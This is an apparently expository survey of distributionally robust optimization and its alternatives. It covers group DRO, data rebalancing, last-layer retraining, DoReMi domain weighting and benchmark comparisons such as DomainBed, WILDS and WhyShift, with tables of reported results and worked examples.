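$$\min_\theta \max_g \Big\{\hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

With $C = 2$, the addition is 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C = 4$ the additions were too large, and the small groups did better while the large ones did worse.

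### The mixture behind a robust model

If the adversary ends up with a particular set of group weights, one could use those weights from the start and train in the ordinary way. The obvious choice is to weight every group equally. In a comparison that searched more widely over settings, equal weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI they gave 64.8%, below both group DRO (77.7%) and ordinary training (66.4%).

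Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, studied whether better weights always exist. Suppose that $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the highest group risk and that the risks are differentiable. They prove that some mixture weights $\lambda_g$ satisfy

$$\sum_g \lambda_g \nabla R_g(\theta^*) = 0,$$

so $\theta^*$ is a stationary point of ordinary training on that mixture. The proof considers all weighted averages of the groups' gradients. If none of these averages were zero, some direction would lower every group's risk at once. A small step in that direction would then lower the highest risk, so $\theta^*$ could not be a local minimum. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a similar result under an extra technical condition. Słowik and Bottou remove that condition and extend the result to some infinite families of distributions.

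For convex losses, a stationary point is a minimum, so training on the right mixture can find the robust model. For non-convex losses, a stationary point may be a maximum of the mixture's risk. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points where the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the two losses gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Słowik and Bottou expect large networks to avoid this problem most of the time, but say a firm conclusion would need more evidence.

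### When one group takes all the weight

A small example shows how the weights depend on the difficulty of each group. Suppose that a model predicts the same number $c$ for everyone and incurs the squared error. In group A the outcome has mean 0 and variance 1. In group B it has mean 2 and variance $v$. The risks are

$$R_A = 1 + c^2, \qquad R_B = v + (2-c)^2.$$

Group DRO moves $c$ towards B's mean until the two risks are equal or $c$ reaches that mean. The table also gives the share of B in the training mixture that would produce the same prediction.

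| Variance in B | Robust prediction | Share of B in the mixture | Risk in A | Risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 75% | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 100% | 5.00 | 9.00 |

If B supplied 10% of the data, ordinary training would predict 0.2 in every row, with a risk of 1.04 in A. Once B's variance reaches 5, group DRO fits only B, although no prediction can remove that variance. The size of B makes no difference to group DRO, so if B were a single clinic with careless records, every other clinic would still get a model fitted to that one.

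Wrong labels can cause the same excessive caution in classification. Suppose 20% of the labels in one group are wrong, all the labels in the other group are correct, and the inputs do not reveal the group. Group DRO then gives the right label a probability of 0.8, however small the noisy group is. If that group supplies 10% of the data, ordinary training gives 0.98. On test data with correct labels, the robust model's log loss is 0.22 in both groups, compared with 0.02 for the ordinary model. If half of the noisy group's training labels were wrong, group DRO would predict 0.5 for every input and learn nothing.

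Słowik and Bottou make this argument in general terms, without an experiment on noisy labels. They point out that a group recorded with bad cameras will always have a higher loss, and that plain DRO then buys small gains for it with a massive loss of performance everywhere else. Their remedy is to subtract a calibration constant $r_g$ from each group's risk:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \{R_g(\theta) - r_g\}.$$

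A natural choice for $r_g$ is the lowest risk a model trained for group $g$ alone can reach, so the objective becomes the highest regret across groups. In the example, these constants are the two variances, and the robust prediction becomes 1.0 in every row.

They also prove that, conversely, any local minimum of ordinary training on any mixture is a local minimum of calibrated DRO with the constants set to the group risks at that point. Even the prediction of 0.2 solves such a problem, with constants that allow a much higher risk in B. Choosing the weights of a dataset therefore means choosing which differences in performance are acceptable, and no single "unbiased" dataset can be right for every purpose.

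Słowik and Bottou therefore advise developers to first find the best performance that the chosen type of model can reach on each group separately. If that is unacceptable for some group, DRO cannot help, since a shared model will not beat one built for that group alone. More data, better records or a better type of model might help. If the separate results are good enough, the developer can use DRO to look for one model that comes close to all of them. The developer should then release that model as a trial and examine the examples it gets most wrong, in case they belong to an unlisted group.

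Even when no group is noisy, equalising performance can make a model much less accurate for the majority. In one illustration, a linear classifier was right for 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority after ordinary training, and for 83% and 82% after DRO. At those rates, DRO gives higher average accuracy only if the minority makes up more than 37% of users.

### Cheaper ways to protect the same groups

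Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether these tasks need an adversary. They tried two ways of balancing the groups. One samples every group equally often during training. The other randomly discards examples before training until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and about 3% of those in CelebA. They ran each method with 50 random combinations of settings, five times per combination.

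Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, suspected that ordinary networks learn the relevant features but give them too little weight in the final layer, which turns features into predictions. An ordinary network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. A network trained with no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water scored 38.4% on the normal test images and 94% on the grey ones.

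Their method keeps the ordinary network but replaces its last layer with one fitted on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. They took this dataset from the validation set, the held-out data normally used to choose settings.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The first four rows come from Idrissi and colleagues and the last from Kirichenko and colleagues. On CivilComments, the model classifies comments as toxic or not toxic.

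| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Discarding data to balance groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

Ordinary training does far better in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in the 2019 results, probably because they searched more widely for good settings. Group DRO's advantage over it shrinks from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. Balancing matches group DRO within the margin of error on every dataset except MultiNLI. Discarding data also cuts the time for one pass from 39 minutes to 5.

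On MultiNLI, group DRO leads the better balancing method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic there. The misleading pattern affects few examples, since only about 7% of the second sentences contain one of the negation words. Balancing by discarding examples removes 96% of the data to eliminate that pattern, whereas group DRO can shift the weights only as far as the losses require.

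Discarding data also depends less on regularisation than group DRO does. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, average worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 1.5 points with discarding and by 10.3 points with group DRO. Reweighting leaves every example in the training set for the network to fit, whereas discarding permanently removes some. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for a linear classifier when the data have heavy tails.

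Retraining the last layer came close to the published worst-group accuracies for group DRO, which were 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the four datasets. Average accuracy was also within two points. The comparison somewhat favours retraining on Waterbirds, because retraining uses a validation set that Sagawa and colleagues built so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Rare combinations therefore make up a larger share of that set than of the training data used by group DRO. Even so, the results suggest that much of the poor worst-group accuracy on these benchmarks comes from the final layer, which can be retrained in minutes.

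### Missing labels and missing groups

All these methods use group labels at some stage. Idrissi and colleagues found that labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them. When they selected models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO's mean result over the four datasets fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. Ordinary training with group labels only in the validation set reached 73.5%. A developer who can label only a few thousand examples should probably start with the validation set, and could then use the same labels to retrain the last layer.

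If there are no attribute labels for training, balancing the classes is a simple substitute. Sampling each class equally often gave a mean worst-group accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 74.1% for Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra copies of the examples the first model got wrong. Both results still relied on group labels for model selection.

Labels that are slightly wrong may do less harm. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups instead of 4. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original groups, compared with 86.7% when training with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

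Lipstick works as a substitute because it is closely related to the attribute that matters. A test group unlike any mixture of the training groups is harder, because the guarantee does not cover it. The robust model also has no special ability to extrapolate to such a group, since by Słowik and Bottou's theorem it is a stationary point of training on some mixture of the training groups. It would therefore still rely on colour in the coloured-digit task.

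Retraining the last layer has a similar limit. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a network's last layer on photographs with random backgrounds, which made the network more accurate when objects appeared against unusual scenery. The retraining helped only slightly on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, where the background is not the main change.

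### From classifiers to language models

A language model predicts the next word or word fragment, called a token, and no model can predict every token with certainty. Its training loss therefore does not usually reach zero, so training has to trade loss on some kinds of text against loss on others, and the robust objective can affect the trained model without extra regularisation. But some kinds of text are much harder to predict than others, and plain group DRO would concentrate on the hardest.

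Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, avoid this by comparing losses with those of a reference model. They first train a small reference model in the ordinary way on the sources of text, or domains, that make up the dataset. They then train a second small model with group DRO on the *excess loss*, the amount by which its loss per token exceeds the reference model's:

$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_i \alpha_i\,\big(L_i(\theta) - L_i(\text{ref})\big).$$

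Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight of domain $i$. Suppose one domain is nearly random text, with a loss of 5.1 for the new model and 5.0 for the reference, while another has losses of 3.0 and 2.5. Plain group DRO would raise the weight of the first domain, but the excess loss is higher in the second (0.5 compared with 0.1), where the model has more to learn.

Finally, they average the domain weights over the robust model's training, discard that model, and use the averaged weights to mix the data for a much larger one. This makes practical use of the equivalence between DRO and a well-chosen mixture.

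DoReMi tested its method on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains, using models with 280 million parameters to find the domain weights and then training a model with 8 billion parameters on the reweighted data. The new weights raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the standard mixture. It also reached the standard mixture's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, and finding the weights took 8% as much computation as training the large model.

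Prediction improved in all 22 domains, including those given less weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very easy or nearly random text, and that training on the domains in between helps it with the rest. The effect was smaller on a dataset with eight domains, where the method did about as well as weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

However, the weights depend on the size of the small models as well as on the data. With small models of 1 billion parameters, the method favoured a different collection of web text. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that there may be several locally good mixtures.

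Group DRO can also protect groups of people who disagree about how a model should respond. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) starts from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to raise the probability of the one people preferred. It replaces the average loss with the highest loss over groups of people, and updates the group weights much as group DRO does.

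Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two responses and 30% prefer the second. If the model must treat everyone alike, ordinary training assigns the first response a preference probability of 0.7, which gives the majority a log loss of 0.36 and the minority 1.20. Worst-case training assigns 0.5, which protects the minority by expressing no preference and gives both groups a loss of 0.69. Ramesh and colleagues reduce this conflict by including the person's group in the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each group. The groups' interests then conflict only to the extent that the model or the data cannot serve them all.

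The paper reports that the method significantly improved results for the worst-off groups on survey data about global opinions and made losses more equal across groups. But it also says that the max-min objective "might be overly conservative" and could reduce average performance, and it explores a compromise between the worst-case and average objectives.

By 2026, researchers were defining groups by the content or difficulty of text as well as by its source. *RobustDebias* (2026) applies group DRO to social bias in language models and groups sentences by whether they contain, for example, gendered or religious terms. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts into bins by difficulty and minimises the highest loss over the bins, so that easy or common prompts do not dominate training. Grouping by difficulty is risky under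 a strict worst case because, like the clinic with careless records, the hardest bin can take all the weight if it contains mostly prompts that the model cannot solve.

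## What large comparisons found, from 2020

Researchers who propose a robust method usually test it on a few datasets that contain the problem it addresses, and its advantage over ordinary training can shrink once both are tuned equally carefully. From 2020, several teams compared many methods under the same conditions.

### New domains and the choice of a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test made from seven image datasets (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). Each dataset consists of several domains, such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object. They hid each domain in turn, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They compared nine algorithms, including ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and group DRO with the domains as groups. For each algorithm and hidden domain, they tried 20 random combinations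 of settings. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Someone then has to pick one of the 20 models. This is easy in ordinary machine learning because held-out data come from the same distribution as the test data. Here the test domain is unknown by definition, so a researcher who tunes on it uses information a real developer would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

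The comparison tested three rules for choosing a model. The first picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the domains left out. The third, the "oracle" rule, uses images from the test domain, but checks each of the 20 fully trained models on them only once. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the test domains. "Digits" is the coloured-digit task, where colour predicts the label in training but is misleading in one of the test domains.

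| Selection rule | All seven: ERM | Group DRO | IRM | Digits: ERM | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 61.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any rule. On the digits, IRM appears useless under the first rule but gains almost 12 points over ordinary training under the oracle rule. The first rule favours models that rely on colour, because colour and label are linked in the same way in the training images and the held-out images from the training domains. Some of the 20 IRM models did better on the test domain, but identifying them required test images.

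Group DRO scored lower than ordinary training under all three rules, mostly because of DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% against 41.2% under the first rule. On the other six datasets, Group DRO averaged 70.9% and ordinary training 71.3%. One possible cause of the DomainNet gap is a training domain much harder than the rest, to which Group DRO would give most of the weight.

The null result is partly due to a stronger baseline. On the PACS dataset, ordinary training reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list. They suspect the improvement came from a larger network, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning, and acknowledge that these might also improve some rival methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that the field had no common standard for training and evaluation before DomainBed.

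DomainBed's main score is also an average, whereas group DRO is designed to improve the worst case. A method that gained 5 points in the hardest of four domains and lost 2 in each of the others would lower the average by 0.25 points.

### Ten shifts from real applications

Koh and colleagues tested group DRO on all ten WILDS datasets. For several datasets, they scored models on the groups or users with the worst results instead of on the average. They chose settings on a separate validation set that also differed from the training data. For camera traps, the training, validation and test photographs all come from different cameras. Scores in the table are percentages, except for PovertyMap, where the score is a correlation.

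| Dataset | Task | Measure | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species at new cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumours at a new hospital | Accuracy | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic changes in cells from new batches | Accuracy | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Activity of molecules with new structures | Average precision | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads at new places and times | Accuracy by domain | 51.2 | 47.9 |
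| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | Land use in later years | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth in new countries | Worse of urban and rural correlation | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | Sentiment of reviews by new users | 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | Code completion in new repositories | Accuracy on methods and classes | 67.9 | 65.9 |

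CivilComments is the only dataset where group DRO helped, and the only one whose test groups all appear in the training data. Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training groups, so a new camera or batch of cells lies outside the uncertainty set. The validation sets were shifted too, so tuning on unshifted data does not explain the poor results on those datasets. The 7-point losses for camera traps and cell images exceed the variation between runs, although some other losses, such as those for Camelyon17 and Amazon, are well within it.

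Even on CivilComments, the adversary may account for only part of the gain. IRM and another method, CORAL, reached about 66%, which Koh and colleagues attribute to their code showing the minority groups more often during training. Group DRO's 70.0% was also far below the 92.2% that ordinary training averaged over the whole test set.

Koh and colleagues chose their ten datasets because the shifts in them hurt ordinary models. They also examined other real shifts, such as reviews of new product categories, but left them out because performance barely fell. Developers therefore can't use the ten datasets to estimate how often shifts do harm, or how much performance robust training would lose when a shift is harmless.

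### Which changes in the mix of groups

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, focused on changes in the mix of groups, which group DRO was designed to handle. They compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best one three times.

They distinguish four problems: an attribute may be misleadingly linked to the label, as backgrounds are in Waterbirds; some attributes may be rare; some classes may be rare; or an attribute may be missing from the training data. In their main comparison, attribute labels were unavailable for both training and model selection, so group DRO had to use the classes as its groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for some of the methods and datasets. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and NICO++ contains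 images of objects in varying contexts. The average covers all 12 datasets.

| Method | CelebA | MultiNLI | CheXpert | NICO++ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6 | 66.4 | 41.7 | 35.0 | 59.9 |
| CVaR-DRO | 60.2 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 27.8 | 57.8 |
| Group DRO over classes | 68.3 | 64.1 | 74.7 | 31.1 | 64.5 |
| Equal sampling of classes | 74.1 | 66.8 | 74.3 | 30.6 | 64.3 |
| Last layer retrained | 73.7 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 38.0 | 66.2 |

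Group DRO's average gain was 4.6 points, but CheXpert alone accounts for 60% of it. Without that dataset, the average gain is 2.0 points. Yang and colleagues found that existing methods helped with misleading attributes and rare classes, but helped little with rare attributes. When attributes were missing, the methods were, if anything, worse than ordinary training. Sampling the classes equally did as well as group DRO, and CVaR-DRO, which concentrates on the highest losses, did worse than ordinary training on average.

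They then trained the network's features and its final classifier separately. Balancing the data for the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for misleading attributes and 11.9 points for rare classes. It did not help with rare attributes, where balancing the data for the features added 1.1 points. Neither helped with missing attributes. The claim that ordinary networks already learn good enough features and only weight them badly therefore seems to hold for some shifts but not for others.

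When to stop training mattered more than most choices of algorithm. Across six datasets, stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points below the best available, and 30.9 points below on CheXpert. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class peaked reduced the gap to 1.8 points on average and 0.4 on CheXpert, and this rule needs no attribute labels. It should work less well when the neglected group does not coincide with a class. On CelebA, where the rare group is blond men, the gap was 5.0 points.

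Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients are ill. A model that detects 5 of them and correctly clears 95% of the healthy patients has a worst-class accuracy of 50% and a precision of 53%. A robust model that gets 80% right in both classes detects 8 of the ill patients but also flags 18 healthy ones, so its precision is only 31%. A hospital might accept the extra false alarms for a serious disease, but a table of worst-group accuracy would not show them.

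### Splitting a drop in two

Conditional shift is more likely in tabular data than in images. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens. Its testbed, WhyShift, draws on five large datasets from the US census and traffic records. The study compared 22 algorithms using more than 86,000 configurations.

To split a fall in performance into its parts, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Let $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ be a model's average loss at input $x$ when the labels follow the source $P$ and the target $Q$. One can compare them only at inputs that occur in both places, so the method defines a shared distribution $S$ with density

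$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is high only where both input densities are high. The total change in loss is then

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\big).$$

The middle term measures conditional shift, because the inputs stay the same and only the labels change. The outer terms measure input shift.

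Suppose a lender's customers are 80% employees and 20% self-employed in one town, and the reverse in another. Its model is wrong for 10% of employees and 20% of the self-employed in the first town, and for 20% and 30% in the second, so its overall error rate rises from 12% to 28%. On the shared distribution, which has equal numbers of both groups, the error rate rises from 15% to 25%. Conditional shift therefore accounts for 10 of the 16 percentage points, and the change in customers for the other 6. The calculation needs labels from the second town, so the lender can use it to explain a failure but not to predict one.

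Liu and colleagues examined 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Conditional shift was the main cause in at least 80% of them (they report both 80% and 87.2% in different passages). They suspect that missing variables cause this shift. An income classifier lost about 10 points of accuracy when they moved it from California to Puerto Rico. Adding each person's English proficiency, which the standard dataset omits, cut the loss to about 2 points, but it made no significant difference for a move to South Dakota.

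They also found that popular fairness benchmarks contain little conditional shift. They trained a model on the largest demographic group, applied it to the smallest, and compared its error with the lowest error any model of that type could reach there. The relative difference was small on several datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. No training method could have gained much on those datasets, so a null result there provides little evidence about DRO.

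### Robust methods against tree ensembles

WhyShift included CVaR and chi-square DRO, trimmed versions of both, and group DRO. The table shows the seven shifts that Liu and colleagues selected for closer study. The drop is the accuracy, in percentage points, lost by a strong XGBoost-type model, which combines many decision trees. The last column shows whether the team judged DRO methods competitive with the other methods.

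| Prediction | Shift | Drop | Due to conditional shift | DRO competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | Yes |
| High income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | No |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | Yes |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | No |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | No |
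| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | No |
| High income | Younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | Yes |

The share of the drop in performance caused by conditional shift does not predict when DRO helps. DRO was competitive where that share was 100%, 82% or 0%, but not where it was 89% or 13%. Tree ensembles performed well on the target in six of the seven cases, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as the other methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that tree ensembles did well on the target because they fitted the source better.

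The comparison is confounded because the DRO methods used neural networks while many of their rivals used trees. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; latest version August 2025) extends the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones. In its analysis of DRO, the type of model and how its settings were chosen affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius did. In slides for *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, the researchers complain that people choose uncertainty sets mainly for mathematical convenience and give little thought to the model class.

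WhyShift's tasks come only from economics and transport. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* provides 15 binary classification tasks, each with a distribution shift, in fields that also include healthcare, education and civic participation. This breadth matters because a missing variable in hospital records may behave differently from one in a census.

### Radius, tuning and conditional shift

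A method can fail in such a comparison because its radius was poorly chosen. WhyShift's main results use settings selected on unshifted validation data, which tend to favour a radius that suits sampling error. When Liu and colleagues instead selected settings on labelled data from Puerto Rico, DRO's accuracy there improved notably, and so did that of tree ensembles, substantially. The default selection rule therefore gave lower accuracy than these methods could reach, but the result doesn't show that DRO outperforms other methods when its radius is well chosen.

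A developer with labelled target data can also train on them. Liu and colleagues added 250 examples from Puerto Rico to the training set and found that they helped more when they came from the kinds of people for whom the relation between inputs and income had changed most. If the developer used the same 250 examples only to compare configurations, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

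Searching a wider range of radii helps only if the range includes one large enough to cover the real shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) compares methods on three census datasets with 2,550 pairs of states each. For chi-square DRO, it searches 117 configurations with radii from 0.0001 to 0.99. On the scale used earlier for chi-square balls, a radius of 0.99 covers a group growing from 10% of the data to just under 40%. Covering growth to 60% would require a radius of 2.8.

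For conditional shift, even a well-chosen radius may not improve accuracy. Suppose 80% of people with a certain income repay their loans in the old town and 40% do in the new one. A chi-square ball needs a radius of 1.0 to contain this change. A flexible classifier trained over that ball may become less confident, but by the 2018 theorem it still predicts repayment, because that is the more common outcome in the training data. In the new town it will be wrong for 60% of these people, as the ordinary classifier would be. This fits the null results on census data, though real models are not flexible enough for the theorem to apply exactly.

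Zhai and colleagues found that outliers can also hide a benefit of robust optimisation. WhyShift includes trimmed versions that address this problem, so outliers are unlikely to fully explain its results.

To separate these causes, researchers need to change the uncertainty set while keeping the model and tuning fixed. The Python library *DRO* (2025) makes this easier by providing 14 DRO formulations and nine ways of fitting them, in 79 working combinations.

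### Large pretrained models

Many of the image models in these studies started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Yang and colleagues tried two larger collections, ImageNet-21K and SWAG, and found consistent and significant gains in worst-group accuracy at each step up. Training on a larger collection first requires no adversary or group labels. Part of the benefit may come from photographs in the larger collections that resemble the rare groups, which would mean those groups are no longer rare for the model.

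The same approach has since been applied to tabular data. A tabular foundation model is trained on many tables and then predicts labels for a new one. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares one such model, TabICL, with older methods on five datasets, without using true group labels. The table gives the average of the mean and worst-group scores over the five datasets, and the worst-group scores on two of them.

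| Method | Mean | Worst group | Worst group: Default | Worst group: Shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 | 28.5 | 50.1 |
| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 | 30.7 | 55.4 |
| TabICL | 73.6 | 47.5 | 31.5 | 56.7 |
| CVaR-DRO | 69.1 | 45.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| Chi-square DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 | 34.2 | 52.4 |
| Kullback-Leibler DRO | 69.0 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 59.7 |

Chi-square DRO raised the worst-group score by 3.1 points over an ordinary neural network but lowered the mean by 2.1 points, so it would have counted as a failure if only means had been compared. TabICL came within 0.3 points of chi-square DRO's worst-group score and had a mean 3.6 points higher.

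The choice of uncertainty set made a large difference on individual datasets. Kullback-Leibler DRO had the best worst-group score in the table on Shoppers and by far the worst on Default. This does not fit easily with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the set matters less than the model and its tuning. However, they studied natural shifts between places and times, and five datasets is a small sample. On Default, CVaR-DRO still beat the pretrained model by 3.1 points for the worst group, so pretraining had not made the robust objective redundant there.

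## Keeping the worst case close to real data, from 2019

When nobody has labelled the groups, a designer can still limit the adversary to distributions that resemble real data. Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) showed why a plain Wasserstein ball may need such a limit in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*. The ball lets the adversary move training points anywhere within a transport budget, which is set by the ball's radius. They trained a robust logistic regression on 20 labelled cases from a breast-cancer dataset and varied the radius. As the radius grew, the model ended up giving both classes a probability of 0.5 on every input, and this happened at a radius much smaller than the distance between the 20 cases and the test data. The predictions were best when the radius was about 1% of that distance.

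Choosing the radius by cross-validation would probably give a value near that 1%. The ball would then act as a mild regulariser, with the true distribution far outside it. Frogner and colleagues also found that a model trained for one radius can do badly on distributions only slightly further away. The worst-case loss over the smaller ball may still be an upper limit on the loss under the true distribution, but not under every distribution equally far away.

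### Limiting the adversary with unlabelled data

Their remedy keeps the ball and adds two constraints. The inputs must follow the distribution $P_X$ seen in a large unlabelled sample, and the share of each label $k$ must lie in an interval $[a_k, b_k]$:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{Q : W_c(Q,\hat P)\le\rho,\;\; Q_X = P_X,\;\; a_k \le Q(Y=k)\le b_k \text{ for every } k\}.$$

Here $\hat P$ is the distribution of the labelled examples. The adversary can now choose only the labels of the unlabelled inputs, not the inputs themselves, and matching each input to a labelled example incurs a transport cost. This cost is high if the adversary labels a tumour malignant when it closely resembles the benign cases and none of the malignant ones.

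The drifting sensor shows how much this can help. With a plain Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho = 1$, the robust predictor ignored the sensor. Now suppose that unlabelled readings from the place of use have mean 1 and variance 1.25, as a drift of 1 would produce. The only way to raise the mean by 1 within that radius is to shift every reading by exactly 1, so the set contains only the true distribution. A predictor that can add a constant then subtracts the drift, and its risk falls from 1.00 to 0.20, the same as with a sensor that has not drifted.

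The radius still matters. Below 1, no distribution satisfies all the constraints. At 1.5, the adversary can use the extra radius to weaken the link between readings and temperatures. If all the variables are normally distributed, the robust predictor then gives the reading a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.8. It guarantees a risk of at most 0.80, twice its actual risk of 0.40. With a plain ball of the same radius, the robust predictor would still give the reading no weight.

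Frogner and colleagues report a similar pattern on real data. If the radius is too small, the set is empty, which is easy to detect because the computed worst-case loss falls without limit. As the radius grows beyond that point, performance stays flat until the model's confidence drops sharply. They therefore suggest using the largest radius that keeps confidence above some level. Keeping the median confidence at 0.7 often gave a radius large enough for the set to include the true distribution.

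Their experiments covered 14 real datasets. For each sample of labelled examples, they set the radius just large enough to include the full dataset, then compared the guaranteed likelihoods, which measure how much probability the model gives to the true labels. On all but one dataset, the plain ball's guarantee was no higher than 0.5, even with 1,000 labels, and the model gave both classes equal probability. With unlabelled data, the guarantee rose above 0.5 on every dataset, at sample sizes where the plain ball had failed. The method needed fewer labels to reach a useful guarantee when it was given the exact class frequencies than when it estimated them from the labelled sample.

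These results concern sampling error, because the labelled and unlabelled examples came from the same distribution. The researchers also used the full dataset to find the radius, which a developer could not do. To handle a shift, the method would need unlabelled data from the new setting, and even then the labels there would be unknown. In the impossibility example with interleaved points, two worlds had the same inputs but opposite labels. The ball excludes one of those worlds only by assuming that nearby inputs tend to have the same label. Training also takes more computation, because each step compares unlabelled inputs with every labelled example.

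### Letting probability flow between neighbours

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs only the training data, so a developer can use it without unlabelled data from the new setting. The method relies on the manifold assumption, which is that high-dimensional data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. For example, a photograph may have thousands of pixels, but nearly all ways of colouring them look nothing like a photograph.

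Liu and colleagues argue that both common types of ball fail to account for this surface. An f-divergence ball limits how much weight can move between examples regardless of how similar they are, so the adversary can easily concentrate weight on scattered errors. In a Wasserstein ball, points move in straight lines and can leave the surface. Geometric DRO instead requires probability to move along paths through the data.

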